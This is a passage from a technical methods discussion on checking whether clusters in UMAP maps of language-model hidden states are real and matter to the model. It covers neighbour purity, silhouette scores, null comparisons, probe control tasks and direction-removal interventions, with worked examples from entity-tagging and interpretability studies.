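Trustworthiness shows that a map is wrong, but not which stage of UMAP caused the error. Van der Hoorn and colleagues therefore score the neighbour graph before UMAP draws it. Each point needs a label, which can be a tag or membership of the saved group. A token's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to tokens with the same label. If a token has links of weight 1.0 and 0.6 to tokens with its own tag and a link of weight 0.4 to a token with a different tag, its precision is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8.

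Their recall measures whether the tokens with one label hang together:

recall = TP / (TP + αF + (1 − α)F′)

TP is the number of tokens with the same label that are linked directly to the token. F is the number of same-label tokens that are not linked directly to it, and F′ is the number that cannot be reached from it by a chain of links through tokens with that label. The user chooses α between 0 and 1. When α is 0, a chain of links is enough for full recall, and when α is 1, every pair needs a direct link.

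In the nerve fibre data, the class that UMAP had split had very high recall at α = 0, so its members formed one connected piece of the graph. The researchers concluded that the layout had produced the split. This is a little too strong as a general rule, because two real clusters joined by a single link also have full recall at α = 0. But the class was whole on the second UMAP map, which makes the conclusion convincing in this case. Some of the class's points had lower precision because they shared links with the class between its parts, so those two classes were close in the graph as well as on the map.

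Recall can also mislead for very common tags. Suppose 100 of the O tokens in the ANERCorp test set lie in small pieces away from the main body. An O token in the main body with 20 direct links to other O tokens then has a recall of 20 / (20 + 100), or 0.17, although a path of links connects it to more than 99% of the other O tokens. The share of each tag's tokens in its largest connected piece is easier to interpret.

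The method can also show that the labels were a poor guide to the groups in the original vectors. In a set of 735 recordings of human movement with six activities, 97% of one activity's link weight stayed within that activity, while the other five activities formed two mixed groups. A map with three groups was therefore faithful, and tuning should not have produced six. Precision rose considerably when the researchers replaced the activity labels with three clusters computed from the data. The increase was partly automatic, because the clusters came from the same vectors and three labels agree by chance more often than six.

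The same researchers use the two scores to choose n_neighbors or t-SNE's perplexity. For the nerve fibres, their search selected a perplexity of 606 overall, but one class needed 1,331 to become connected, and larger values drew other classes together. Tuning the graph this way is unsuitable for testing whether the tags form clusters, because the search favours settings that agree with the tags.

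### Checking the arrangement of the groups

A map can keep groups intact and still misrepresent how they lie relative to one another. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, measure this with angles. They take a token i from one class and two tokens j and k from another, and compare the angle at i in the full space with the angle on the map:

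CADI = average of (cos θ_full − cos θ_map)²

A score of zero is perfect. If tokens i, j and k are equally far apart in the full space, the angle at i is 60° and its cosine is 0.5. If the map then shows j and k close together and i far away, the cosine on the map is nearly 1 and the triple contributes about 0.25. A wide gap around a tight clump therefore raises the index unless the full space has the same shape. Sampling 40 triples per data point gave stable values, so the calculation is quick.

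Other scores for class structure sometimes rank a random map above a more informative one. Gunaratne and colleagues placed points at random as a baseline for 19 data sets, and every rival score made this mistake at least once, while their index always ranked the random map last. They also report that their own method, trained to minimise the index, scored best on it, but this isn't independent evidence for either the method or the index.

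The index does not measure whether groups are separate. On five nested spheres, UMAP maps scored better as n_neighbors and min_dist rose, but the best-scoring maps partly merged neighbouring spheres. For entity tags, the overall value would also give little information about the entities, because larger classes count for more. In the ANERCorp test set, over 95% of all possible triples compare two O tokens from the position of an entity token. The average for each pair of tags is more useful. For example, one such average measures how the B-ORG tokens are spread as seen from B-LOC.

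### Neighbour purity

The most direct test in the full space does not use the map. For each token, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbours among the 768-dimensional vectors and calculates the share with the same tag as the token. This share is called neighbour purity. The precision measure of van der Hoorn and colleagues is a weighted version of it on UMAP's own graph.

The score means nothing without its chance level. In the ANERCorp test set, where 13.5% of the words belong to entities, the probability that two random words agree on whether they are part of an entity is:

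0.865² + 0.135² ≈ 0.77

With all nine tags, the purity expected by chance is still about 0.75, because agreement between two O tokens accounts for nearly all of it. An average purity of 0.80 would therefore be barely better than chance. Chance levels are far lower for the rare tags. For the first word of a miscellaneous name, the expected purity is 234 / 25,007, or about 0.009, so a purity of 0.5 would be more than 50 times the chance level. Because chance levels differ this much, purity should always be reported separately for each tag.

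Excluding neighbours that are the same word or come from the same sentence makes the purity score stricter. If purity then drops sharply, the tokens are grouped by word or sentence, and their shared tag is a by-product.

### Silhouette scores

The silhouette score measures how wide the gap around a group is, which purity does not. Noise in hundreds of coordinates can push a group's silhouette score close to 0 while its purity stays close to 1. Such a group does exist in the original vectors, but the gap around it is narrow compared with its spread.

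A silhouette score can be negative for a perfectly separate group. Suppose one group covers a sphere of radius 1 and another covers a concentric sphere of radius 2. A point on the outer sphere is on average 2.67 away from its own group and 2.17 from the inner one, which gives a score of −0.19. Gunaratne and colleagues point out that the score assumes compact, roughly round groups. A tag whose tokens form several scattered groups can also score badly, although a linear head may classify those tokens well.

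The choice of distance also changes the scale of the silhouette score. If the Euclidean distances between unit-length vectors are 1 within groups and 1.5 between them, the score is 0.33. The same vectors have cosine distances of 0.5 and 1.125, which give a score of 0.56. Younes uses cosine distance, so his scores are not comparable with Euclidean ones.

He computed a score for every token in the last layer, first grouping the tokens by the annotators' tags and then by the model's predictions. The English averages were consistently higher than the Arabic ones. Among the English entity tags, I-PER and B-PER scored highest. In Arabic, I-MISC had a negative average, so its tokens were typically closer to tokens with another tag than to one another, and B-MISC was only slightly positive. These scores are better evidence than two UMAP maps that the English tags are more distinct than the Arabic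 ones. Part of the difference may still come from the annotations, because a wrongly tagged word gets a low score even if the model represents it well.

The displaced words that formed a dense group on the Arabic map had very low or negative scores. The score measured how well each token fitted its tag, and the group's members had several different tags, so the low scores do not show that the group is absent from the original vectors. To test the group itself, the researcher would recompute the scores with group membership as the label.

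#### Silhouette and confidence

Younes's 2026 paper also compares each token's silhouette score with the model's confidence. The correlation was 0.65 for locations and 0.28 for miscellaneous names, so a straight line explains about 42% and 8% of the variation, respectively. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with only the 235 first words of miscellaneous names, the 95% interval around 0.28 would run from about 0.16 to 0.39, or a little wider because repeated words are not independent observations.

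Younes concludes that the model is well calibrated for locations and poorly calibrated for miscellaneous names. Calibration means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, which a correlation between confidence and silhouette score does not measure. The model's errors are a simpler explanation for the weaker correlation among miscellaneous names. When the model confidently tags one of these names as O, the token usually lies among O tokens, so its silhouette score is low despite the high confidence, which weakens the correlation. The model missed 37% of miscellaneous names and only 7% of locations, so the weaker correlation may mostly reflect the lower recall. Repeating the calculation on correctly tagged tokens alone would settle this.

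### Scoring separation by predicted tags

In both languages, silhouette scores were slightly higher for predicted tags than for true ones. Younes suggests this could be a sign of overfitting. But the head computes its predictions from the same vectors, so predicted tags would score somewhat higher even without overfitting.

Suppose three tokens tagged A lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and two tagged B lie at 8 and 10. The annotators tagged a sixth token, at 9, as A, but the model predicts B. Its average distance is 8 to the other A tokens and 1 to the B tokens. Its silhouette score is (1 − 8) / 8 = −0.875 with the annotators' tag and +0.875 with the predicted tag. When the model makes this kind of error, the predicted tag fits the token's position better than the annotators' tag, whether or not the model has overfitted.

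Predicted tags can give a good silhouette score even when the data has no groups. If points on a line follow a single bell curve and a classifier splits them at the middle, the two halves have an average score of about 0.55. The circularity is only partial, because the score also depends on the shape of the data. The same split through a cloud that varies equally in 768 directions gives about 0.001. Fine-tuned hidden states often vary mostly in a few directions, so predicted tags may raise the score substantially in practice.

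One of DeformAR's linked plots has the same problem. It plots each token's silhouette score under its true tag against its score under the predicted tag, and most errors lie where the scores are low or differ. Younes concludes that the quality of the representation directly predicts errors. But when a token is tagged correctly, the two tags are identical, so its scores can differ only because of other tokens' tags. A large difference therefore nearly always marks an error by construction. Using only the scores under the true tags avoids this problem, and a fairer test would use those scores to predict the errors of a second model trained with a different seed.

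### Clustering the full vectors

A researcher can also let an algorithm form groups without seeing the tags and then compare the two. The comparison has two parts. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains a single tag, and completeness is high if each tag falls into a single cluster. With C for the tags, K for the clusters and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C | K) / H(C)

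completeness = 1 − H(K | C) / H(K)

H(C | K) is the uncertainty that remains about a token's tag once you know its cluster. V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness.

Younes scaled the last layer's hidden states to length 1 and ran k-means, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of compact clusters. He used three clusters for the position markers B, I and O, four for the entity types, and nine for the full tags.

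| Clusters | Language | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Arabic | 0.638 | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| 3 | English | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| 4 | Arabic | 0.684 | 0.416 | 0.518 |
| 4 | English | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.728 |
| 9 | Arabic | 0.743 | 0.290 | 0.417 |
| 9 | English | 0.889 | 0.725 | 0.799 |

English scores higher on every measure at every level. The thesis gives three as the best number of clusters for both languages, but later in the same paragraph gives nine for English. By V-measure, three is best for both languages, and of the three English scores only homogeneity peaks at nine. The ranking matters little because each row compares the clusters with a different set of labels. The row for four clusters is also at a disadvantage because the four entity types and O make five groups, so at least two must share a cluster.

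The low Arabic completeness does not mean that the tags are thoroughly mixed, because k-means tends to divide a very large group before it separates small ones. With four clusters, it split the Arabic O tokens in two and left locations, organisations and miscellaneous names together. Homogeneity is the better measure of mixing. At nine clusters, the languages differ by 0.15 in homogeneity and 0.44 in completeness. The large share of O tokens cannot explain the whole difference between the languages, because O is almost as common in the English test set (82.5% of words) as in the Arabic one (86.5%).

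Chance is not a concern for these scores, because random clusters would have a homogeneity of about 0.002 with nine clusters, nine tags and 25,008 tokens. In a sample of 1,000 tokens it would be about 0.05, and higher still in smaller samples.

### Comparing with null cases

A null case is a data set that lacks the structure under test but goes through exactly the same steps. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the tags among the tokens, keeping the vectors and their neighbours fixed. The researcher does this a thousand times and recalculates purity after each shuffle. At k = 15, the 235 first words of miscellaneous names have 3,525 neighbours in total, and in a typical shuffle about 33 of these would also be tagged as the first word of a miscellaneous name.

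Almost any real data will beat this, because shuffling destroys the link between words and tags along with everything else. Two stricter versions are more informative:

- Give each distinct word the tags of another word that occurs equally often. All occurrences of "Egypt" then still share a tag, so repetition alone can no longer produce a good result.
- Shuffle tags only among occurrences of the same word. If purity is higher with the real tags, the hidden states reflect something about the tag beyond the identity of the word. Only words with several tags contribute, so the test needs plenty of them.

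Shuffled tags cannot test an island that the researcher found by eye. UMAP placed its members together because they were linked, so their purity will be high even if the data contain no clusters. The right comparison is a structureless cloud with the same overall shape. From the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states, the researcher generates artificial vectors:

h* = μ + Lz

Here z is a list of 768 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = Σ. The artificial cloud stretches in the same directions as the real one but has no gaps. It should have as many points as the real data and be analyzed with the same distance measure, UMAP settings and clustering.

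Matching the covariance matters because the chance level of a silhouette score depends on it. Two groups on a line, centred at −5 and 5 and each with a standard deviation of 1, have an average score of about 0.89. A single bell curve with the same overall variance, cut in half by k-means, scores about 0.55. The evidence for two groups is therefore how far 0.89 is above 0.55, rather than above 0.

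With 19 artificial data sets, the researcher can circle the most isolated island on each map and compute its purity and silhouette score in the full space. If the real data came from the same kind of cloud as the artificial data, the real island would have the best score of the 20 only one time in 20. A colleague who has not seen the real map can also try to pick it out from the 19 artificial ones, which tests whether its visible groups are unusual.

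Beating this null does not prove that there are clusters, because hidden states that are skewed, curved or full of outliers also differ from a normal distribution. Removing tokens with extreme values shows whether they caused the difference. Plotting the tokens along the line between the centre of the group and the centre of its nearest neighbours shows whether the number of tokens dips between the two centres or slopes continuously. The line should be fitted on one half of the sentences and the plotted tokens taken from the other, because a line fitted to a few hundred tokens in 768 dimensions can separate them by chance.

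### Drawing the groups that pass

Once a group has passed these tests, the researcher may want a figure that relies less on UMAP. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) describes a method that clusters the full vectors first, draws each cluster separately, and then shifts, rotates or reflects the drawings so that distances between clusters match those in the full space as closely as possible. If the clusters overlap, a scaling factor widens the gaps. The groups in the figure are the ones the clustering algorithm found in the full space. The method will also draw arbitrary slices of a continuous cloud as separate islands, so it cannot replace the null test, which should come first.

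Even this kind of map can arrange groups arbitrarily. Coda and colleagues tried it on 5,000 points in ten clusters, all the same distance from one another. The map placed some clusters side by side and others on opposite sides of the figure. The researchers note that these positions mean little.

*ClusterGraph* (Dłotko, Gurnari et al., 2024) avoids the problem by measuring the distances between clusters in the full space and printing them on lines that connect the clusters. In its example, one cluster is at distance 1 from three others, which are 2 apart from one another. No Euclidean space of any dimension can hold this arrangement. In the best flat drawing, the three clusters are only about 1.73 times as far from one another as they are from the first. Cosine distances can easily produce the full ratio of 2. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are at cosine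 distance 1 from one another, and all three are at distance 0.5 from (½, ½, ½, ½). Nine entity tags have only 36 distances between them, few enough to print in a table beside the map.

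## Whether a real cluster shows how the model works

Different kinds of text usually produce different vectors, so a cluster can pass every test in the full space and still be weak evidence of how the model works. For example, the English "Japan" tokens from sports results may form a real group only because every line of results has the same format. There are three claims to separate, and each needs its own evidence.

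| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vectors form a group | Tests in the full space, repeated on text from another source |
| Training produced the group | The same measurements on an untrained and a pretrained copy of the model |
| The model's output depends on the group | A change to the vectors that changes the predictions |

Each claim needs its own evidence, because training can produce a group that has no effect on the output, and the output can depend on a difference between words that was already there before training.

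### Groups that come from the text

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the word "die" and used UMAP to plot the word's hidden states in BERT-base. The plot had separate clusters for three meanings of the word. Within one cluster, the points were roughly ordered by how many people had died.

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" also tested whether word senses occupy different places in the full space. It averaged the vectors of each word sense in a labelled corpus and assigned each test word to the sense with the nearest average. This simple classifier reached an F1 of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. The improvement supports the idea, but it is modest compared with the crisp clusters for "die". The two results are compatible because the test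 covered many words and finer distinctions. However, a map of one well-chosen word is a poor guide to the rest of the vocabulary.

A study of a radio receiver had the opposite outcome. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied DeepRx, a convolutional network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy signal. They summarised one layer's activations for each input and grouped the summaries with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves other points unassigned. In one comparison they changed only whether UMAP came first:

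| | UMAP to five dimensions, then clustering | Clustering without UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs assigned to a cluster | About 24,000 | About 19,000 |
| Clusters | 1,176 | 139 |
| Physical interpretation | None that was clear | Some clusters at high and low signal-to-noise ratios |

In the DeepRx study, using UMAP put more inputs into clusters but made the clusters harder to explain. The researchers suspect that UMAP split a continuous structure into pieces. Their two-dimensional UMAP plots support this by showing a continuous band ordered mainly by signal-to-noise ratio. However, they judged the clusters' meaning by inspection. Even without UMAP, they found no strong clusters in the layer they examined most closely. DeepRx is not a transformer, but UMAP can split gradual variation in any kind of data, as it did with Irizarry's genetic data.

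Even a group that exists in the full space may reflect only where the text came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels through BERT-base without fine-tuning it. They represented each sentence by the last hidden state of its start marker. The UMAP plot had a distinct cluster for each of the four datasets. A linear classifier could also easily tell most of the datasets apart in the full space, so the clusters were real.

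The researchers then looked for meaning in single coordinates by reading the ten sentences with the highest value in each. For coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia collections described events on particular dates, and those in the novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. An explanation of coordinate 221 based on only one dataset would have seemed convincing but failed on the next.

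To find out how common this was, they chose random coordinates, random directions through the space, and random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing how it had been chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values on a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
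| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT's representation space looked just as meaningful as its individual coordinates. Their main explanation is that similar sentences lie close together throughout the space. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore similar to one another, but the kind of sentence differs between datasets. A coherent list of examples shows that nearby vectors come from similar sentences, but not that the model uses the direction to represent a concept.

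Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. The researchers tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is far above chance, but most patterns found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

The equivalent check for a map of entity tags needs a second corpus. The researcher runs this corpus through the same model, finds its tokens nearest to the centre of the original group, and reads them. If the tokens nearest to a group of locations from sports results all come from other lists and tables, the group's members share a format more than a meaning.

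Editing the input is another easy test. Ning and colleagues found that the first token's vectors are unusually long in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. LLaMA's inputs always begin with a start marker, which could have been the cause, so they gave the models every vocabulary token by itself as the first token. The effect was not limited to the marker, which makes position the better explanation. A researcher could put "Japan" into an ordinary sentence, or return one of DeformAR's displaced words to its original place, and see whether the token leaves its group.

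### Whether training produced the group

The basic comparison runs the same text through three copies of the model: an untrained one with random weights, the pretrained one and the fine-tuned one. The researcher measures the group in the full space of each copy, for example by neighbour purity. If the group appears in all three, the text and the architecture are enough to explain it. If it appears in the pretrained copy but not in the untrained one, it probably comes from pretraining. The group is good evidence for an effect of fine-tuning only if it appears in the fine-tuned copy alone.

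Repeated words can cluster in a transformer even before training, which makes untrained models a stronger baseline than they may seem. Every occurrence of "Egypt" starts from the same vocabulary vector, even if that vector is random, and each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. Since random weights differ from one draw to the next, it is best to use several untrained copies.

Fine-tuning can also change the vectors in ways largely unrelated to the tags. Comparison with another copy of the model, fine-tuned on shuffled tags with the same settings, helps distinguish the effect of the tags from that of additional training. Clear separation of the tags in the last layer is less surprising, because it lowers the training loss.

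In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) measured grouping without a UMAP plot. They used manifold capacity, which estimates how many groups a linear classifier can separate per dimension of the space. Manifold capacity has a known lower bound for data without group structure, and randomly initialised language models stayed close to that bound. In pretrained BERT, they measured groups defined by properties such as word, part of speech and entity tag.

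The results depended on whether the word was masked in BERT's input. When a mask token replaced it, words and entity tags became easier to separate from layer to layer, so the model was building the groups from context. When the word was visible, as it is on a normal map of entity tags, separability was highest at the input and then fell, though less for tags than for words. Much of the tag structure in pretrained BERT therefore comes from the words themselves. Mapping masked tokens would show how much comes from context.

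Saved checkpoints let researchers follow a group as it forms. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model* for a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Each point in their maps is a token in context, described by 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, rather than by its hidden state. To calculate a susceptibility, they make small random changes to the head's weights and record how the loss on that token varies with the model's overall loss. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

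After 900 of the 50,000 training steps, the UMAP plot showed little sorting by token type. By step 17,500, types such as word endings and repeated sequences formed clear bands. The researchers also noticed a protrusion of spaces and line breaks, which they call the spacing fin. Tokens further along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces.

Wang and colleagues limit their claims to large features that depend on which points are close together, and argue that UMAP preserved these. They varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and discarded anything that did not appear on every map. They also averaged the original susceptibilities and found that the averages changed with the number of preceding spaces. This is better evidence for the fin than its shape is. The fin appeared in all four training runs, although at one stage it broke away from the main body in only two of them.

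These checks are good evidence that training produced the structure. They are weaker evidence that the model has machinery for counting spaces, and the researchers say they cannot yet explain how it would work. Susceptibilities come from changes in the weights, so they are closer to the model's predictions than hidden states are, but a pattern in them does not show which computation the model performs. The researchers also warn that the result may depend on the tokeniser and may not hold in larger models.

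In Ning and colleagues' maps of the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the outputs of the attention steps lie apart from those of the feed-forward steps. This separation still needs this kind of comparison, because the two steps perform different calculations and their outputs might differ even with random weights. Mapping an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the separation training adds.

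### Probes and control tasks

A probe can find information that a map doesn't show, such as a feature with too little effect on distance to create a cluster. But a successful probe may have learned the task from its own training data. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could learn to recognise the word "walk" and label it a verb without using any information about its role in the sentence.

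Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each distinct word a random tag, drawn so that the tags are about as common as in the real data, and use the same tag wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always be an adjective and "Egypt" always a preposition. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The researchers train one probe on the real tags and an identical one on the random tags, and subtract:

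selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on 45 part-of-speech tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent layers.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
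| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar. Making the probes smaller reduced memorisation and hardly affected accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

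Control tasks can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained model. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with random ones but kept its trained word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the random layers and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone suggests that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 on the random layers and 31.4 on the trained layer. The probe could rely less on word identity in the trained layer, so its accuracy there probably depended more on what the model had learned about context.

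The method needs two changes for entity tags. A probe that always answers O scores 86.5% on the ANERCorp test set and about as much on a control task with the same mix of tags, so selectivity could hardly exceed 13.5 points. F1 on the entity tags is therefore a better measure than accuracy. The researcher should also score words that appear in the probe's training data separately from words that don't. A probe can only guess the random tag of a name it hasn't seen, so new names lower the control score whatever the vectors contain.

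A probe for entity tags adds little in the last layer of the fine-tuned model, because the classification head is already a linear classifier trained on that layer's vectors. Probes are more useful in earlier layers, in the pretrained model, and for properties the head does not predict, such as whether a word comes from a list of results.

Later work questions what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a random model's vectors. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the vectors, as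 well as how much it can memorise.

This is only a partial drawback for someone checking a cluster, because they want to know whether word identity could explain the result. Low selectivity means that it could, but does not prove that the vectors lack the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets low selectivity with similar caution.

The arbitrary labels should match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from a hidden state, and the suspected shortcut is the state's position in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The score is the probability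 that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the stricter control, by an average of 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their results. The same design would suit DeformAR's displaced words, which often come first in the sentence.

### Whether the output depends on the group

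Even a highly selective probe shows only that the vectors contain the information. To find out whether the output depends on it, the researcher has to alter the vectors and see whether the predictions change.

In the last layer of an entity tagger, a calculation is enough. The head computes z = Wh + b, so moving a hidden state by a vector d changes the gap between the scores of tags k and l by:

(w_k − w_l)·d

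Suppose, in two dimensions, that locations from news articles lie around (4, 0) and locations from sports results around (4, 6). If w for B-LOC minus w for O is (1, 0) and the bias is zero, both groups have a score gap of 4. The groups are separate, but merging them would not change the choice between these two tags. If that difference is instead (1, −0.5), the gap for the sports results falls to 1. With only these two tags, the probability of B-LOC would then be 0.98 for the news articles and 0.73 for the sports results. The groups are 6 apart in both cases, but the head's weights determine whether that distance affects the tag scores.

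In an earlier layer, later computations can amplify or remove the difference, so the researcher needs to intervene while the model is running:

1. Use half of the sentences to find the average vector of the group and of other tokens with the same tag. Subtract the second average from the first to get d.
2. In the remaining sentences, subtract d from the hidden states of the group's tokens and let the later layers run.
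3. Record how many predictions change and how far the probabilities move.
4. Repeat with shifts of the same length in random directions along which the vectors vary about as much.

Using tokens with the same tag prevents the shift from turning one tag into another. If the real shift has a much larger effect than the random ones, the predictions depend on the difference between the two groups.

Researchers also remove a direction instead of shifting along it. For a direction u of length 1, the new vector is:

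h′ = h − (h·u)u

This sets the component along u to zero. If that component is normally around 10, every vector ends up far from its usual position, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting the component to its average value instead avoids this problem.

#### Removing a direction is not enough

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) made UMAP plots of 636 short sentences scored from −5 (despair) to 5 (calm and connection). The plots for five models showed a gradient from low to high scores. In one model, a linear probe explained 79% of the variation in the scores. After Zhao removed the probe's direction from the representations, a new probe explained 50%. When Zhao instead removed a direction learned from shuffled scores, the figure stayed at 79%.

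The direction therefore contained much of the information about the scores, but much also remained elsewhere. Zhao tested the altered vectors only with probes and did not put them back into the model, so the experiment does not show whether the information affects any output.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) also tested the effect on the output. The experiments used small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. The tasks included tracking whether the number of ones so far in a binary string was odd or even (parity), tracking how deeply brackets were nested, and combining a series of permutations. For each of 15 combinations of architecture and task, Jiang trained four models from different seeds, fitted a linear probe for the correct answer, removed the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe.

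The information was still there after that one direction was removed. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a transformer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba model on parity. Of the 60 trained models, 58 stayed within 0.02 of their original probe accuracy. Yet the removal reduced the models' accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third.

Suppose, for example, that a model stores the answer y twice in a two-number vector, (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the answer. The model's output fails if the rest of the model uses the first copy, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs the information, because the vector still contains it.

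Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all of these directions from the running model lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. The single-direction test could be badly wrong. For a pretrained Mamba model on parity, removing one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, while removing the full set eliminated nearly all of it.

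Part of that failure came from standardisation. A probe trained on standardised vectors gives a direction in the rescaled space. Converting it back to the original space divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which favours coordinates that hardly vary. In the Mamba model, the vectors varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so removing it changed very little. A researcher who has standardised the vectors for a map should check for this before intervening.

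The software can also read one vector and change a different one. For one family of transformers, a common library returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation step, but an intervention on the last layer changes the vector before that step. Jiang avoided this problem by reading and changing the same vector throughout.

Jiang's results are strong evidence against trusting a single direction. They are less surprising as a finding about models, because the probes predicted the same answers the models were trained to give, and removing every linear trace of those answers should reduce accuracy. The method would be more informative for a property that is not an output label, such as whether a location comes from a sports result. However, it may leave nonlinear traces, and removing many directions can cause general damage. On the bracket task, even removing random directions began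 to reduce accuracy once there were more than 32.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a vector within a chosen subspace can activate a pathway the model does not normally use, changing the output as if the intended feature had changed. They called this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that this definition also covers explanations most researchers would want to accept. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the interventions. The dispute is a reason to keep altered vectors close to naturally occurring ones and to test them on new sentences.

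#### Information that is easy to read may not be where the model needs it

In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, the probe worked best several layers after the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. A clear cluster or an accurate probe is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on the information.

Lin (2024) found a similar mismatch in an earlier study, *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, which fine-tuned GPT-2 on written versions of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt specified whether motion or colour mattered and gave numbers for both, and the model had to choose left or right. A UMAP plot of the last layer's hidden states was organised by the token's position in the prompt, with no apparent relation to the context, the evidence or the choice.

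Lin then trained logistic regression classifiers to predict these variables from the hidden states, with shuffled labels as a baseline. Information relevant to the decision increased towards the end of the prompt, although the map had not shown it. The shuffled baseline rules out chance, but the classifiers could still have relied on shortcuts such as recognising particular numbers.

Lin also switched off attention heads one at a time. The fine-tuned model relied mostly on heads in later layers, where the choice was also easier to read. A second GPT-2, trained on the task from scratch, relied on heads in the first layer, where the choice was harder to read than in later layers. Those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt, so they may have supplied the evidence for a decision made later. The experiment shows which heads the models needed, but it doesn't test whether the groups of hidden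 states on the map affected the output. Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative.

### Where the cases agree

| Study | Main pattern on the map | Check outside the map |
|---|---|---|
| Coenen and colleagues | Senses of "die" | Classifier using the average vector of each sense |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Source dataset | Linear classifier on the full vectors |
| Lin | Position in the prompt | Classifiers with shuffled labels, and removal of attention heads |
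| Wang and colleagues | Type of token, and number of preceding spaces | Average susceptibilities, training checkpoints and four training runs |
| Tuononen and colleagues | Signal-to-noise ratio | Clustering without UMAP |
| Zhao | Emotional score | Probes with shuffled scores, and removal of a direction |

In all six studies, the main pattern followed a property of the input that the researchers could name without looking inside the model. The model may still use that property. A radio receiver can work better by responding to the signal-to-noise ratio, and a language model needs to distinguish word senses. But the same pattern would appear if the vectors encoded the property and the model never used it.

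The checks outside the map also changed the conclusions. They revealed decision variables missing from Lin's map and undermined the 1,176 clusters in the radio receiver. For word senses and the spacing fin, they supported the map and gave a better idea of how far to trust it.

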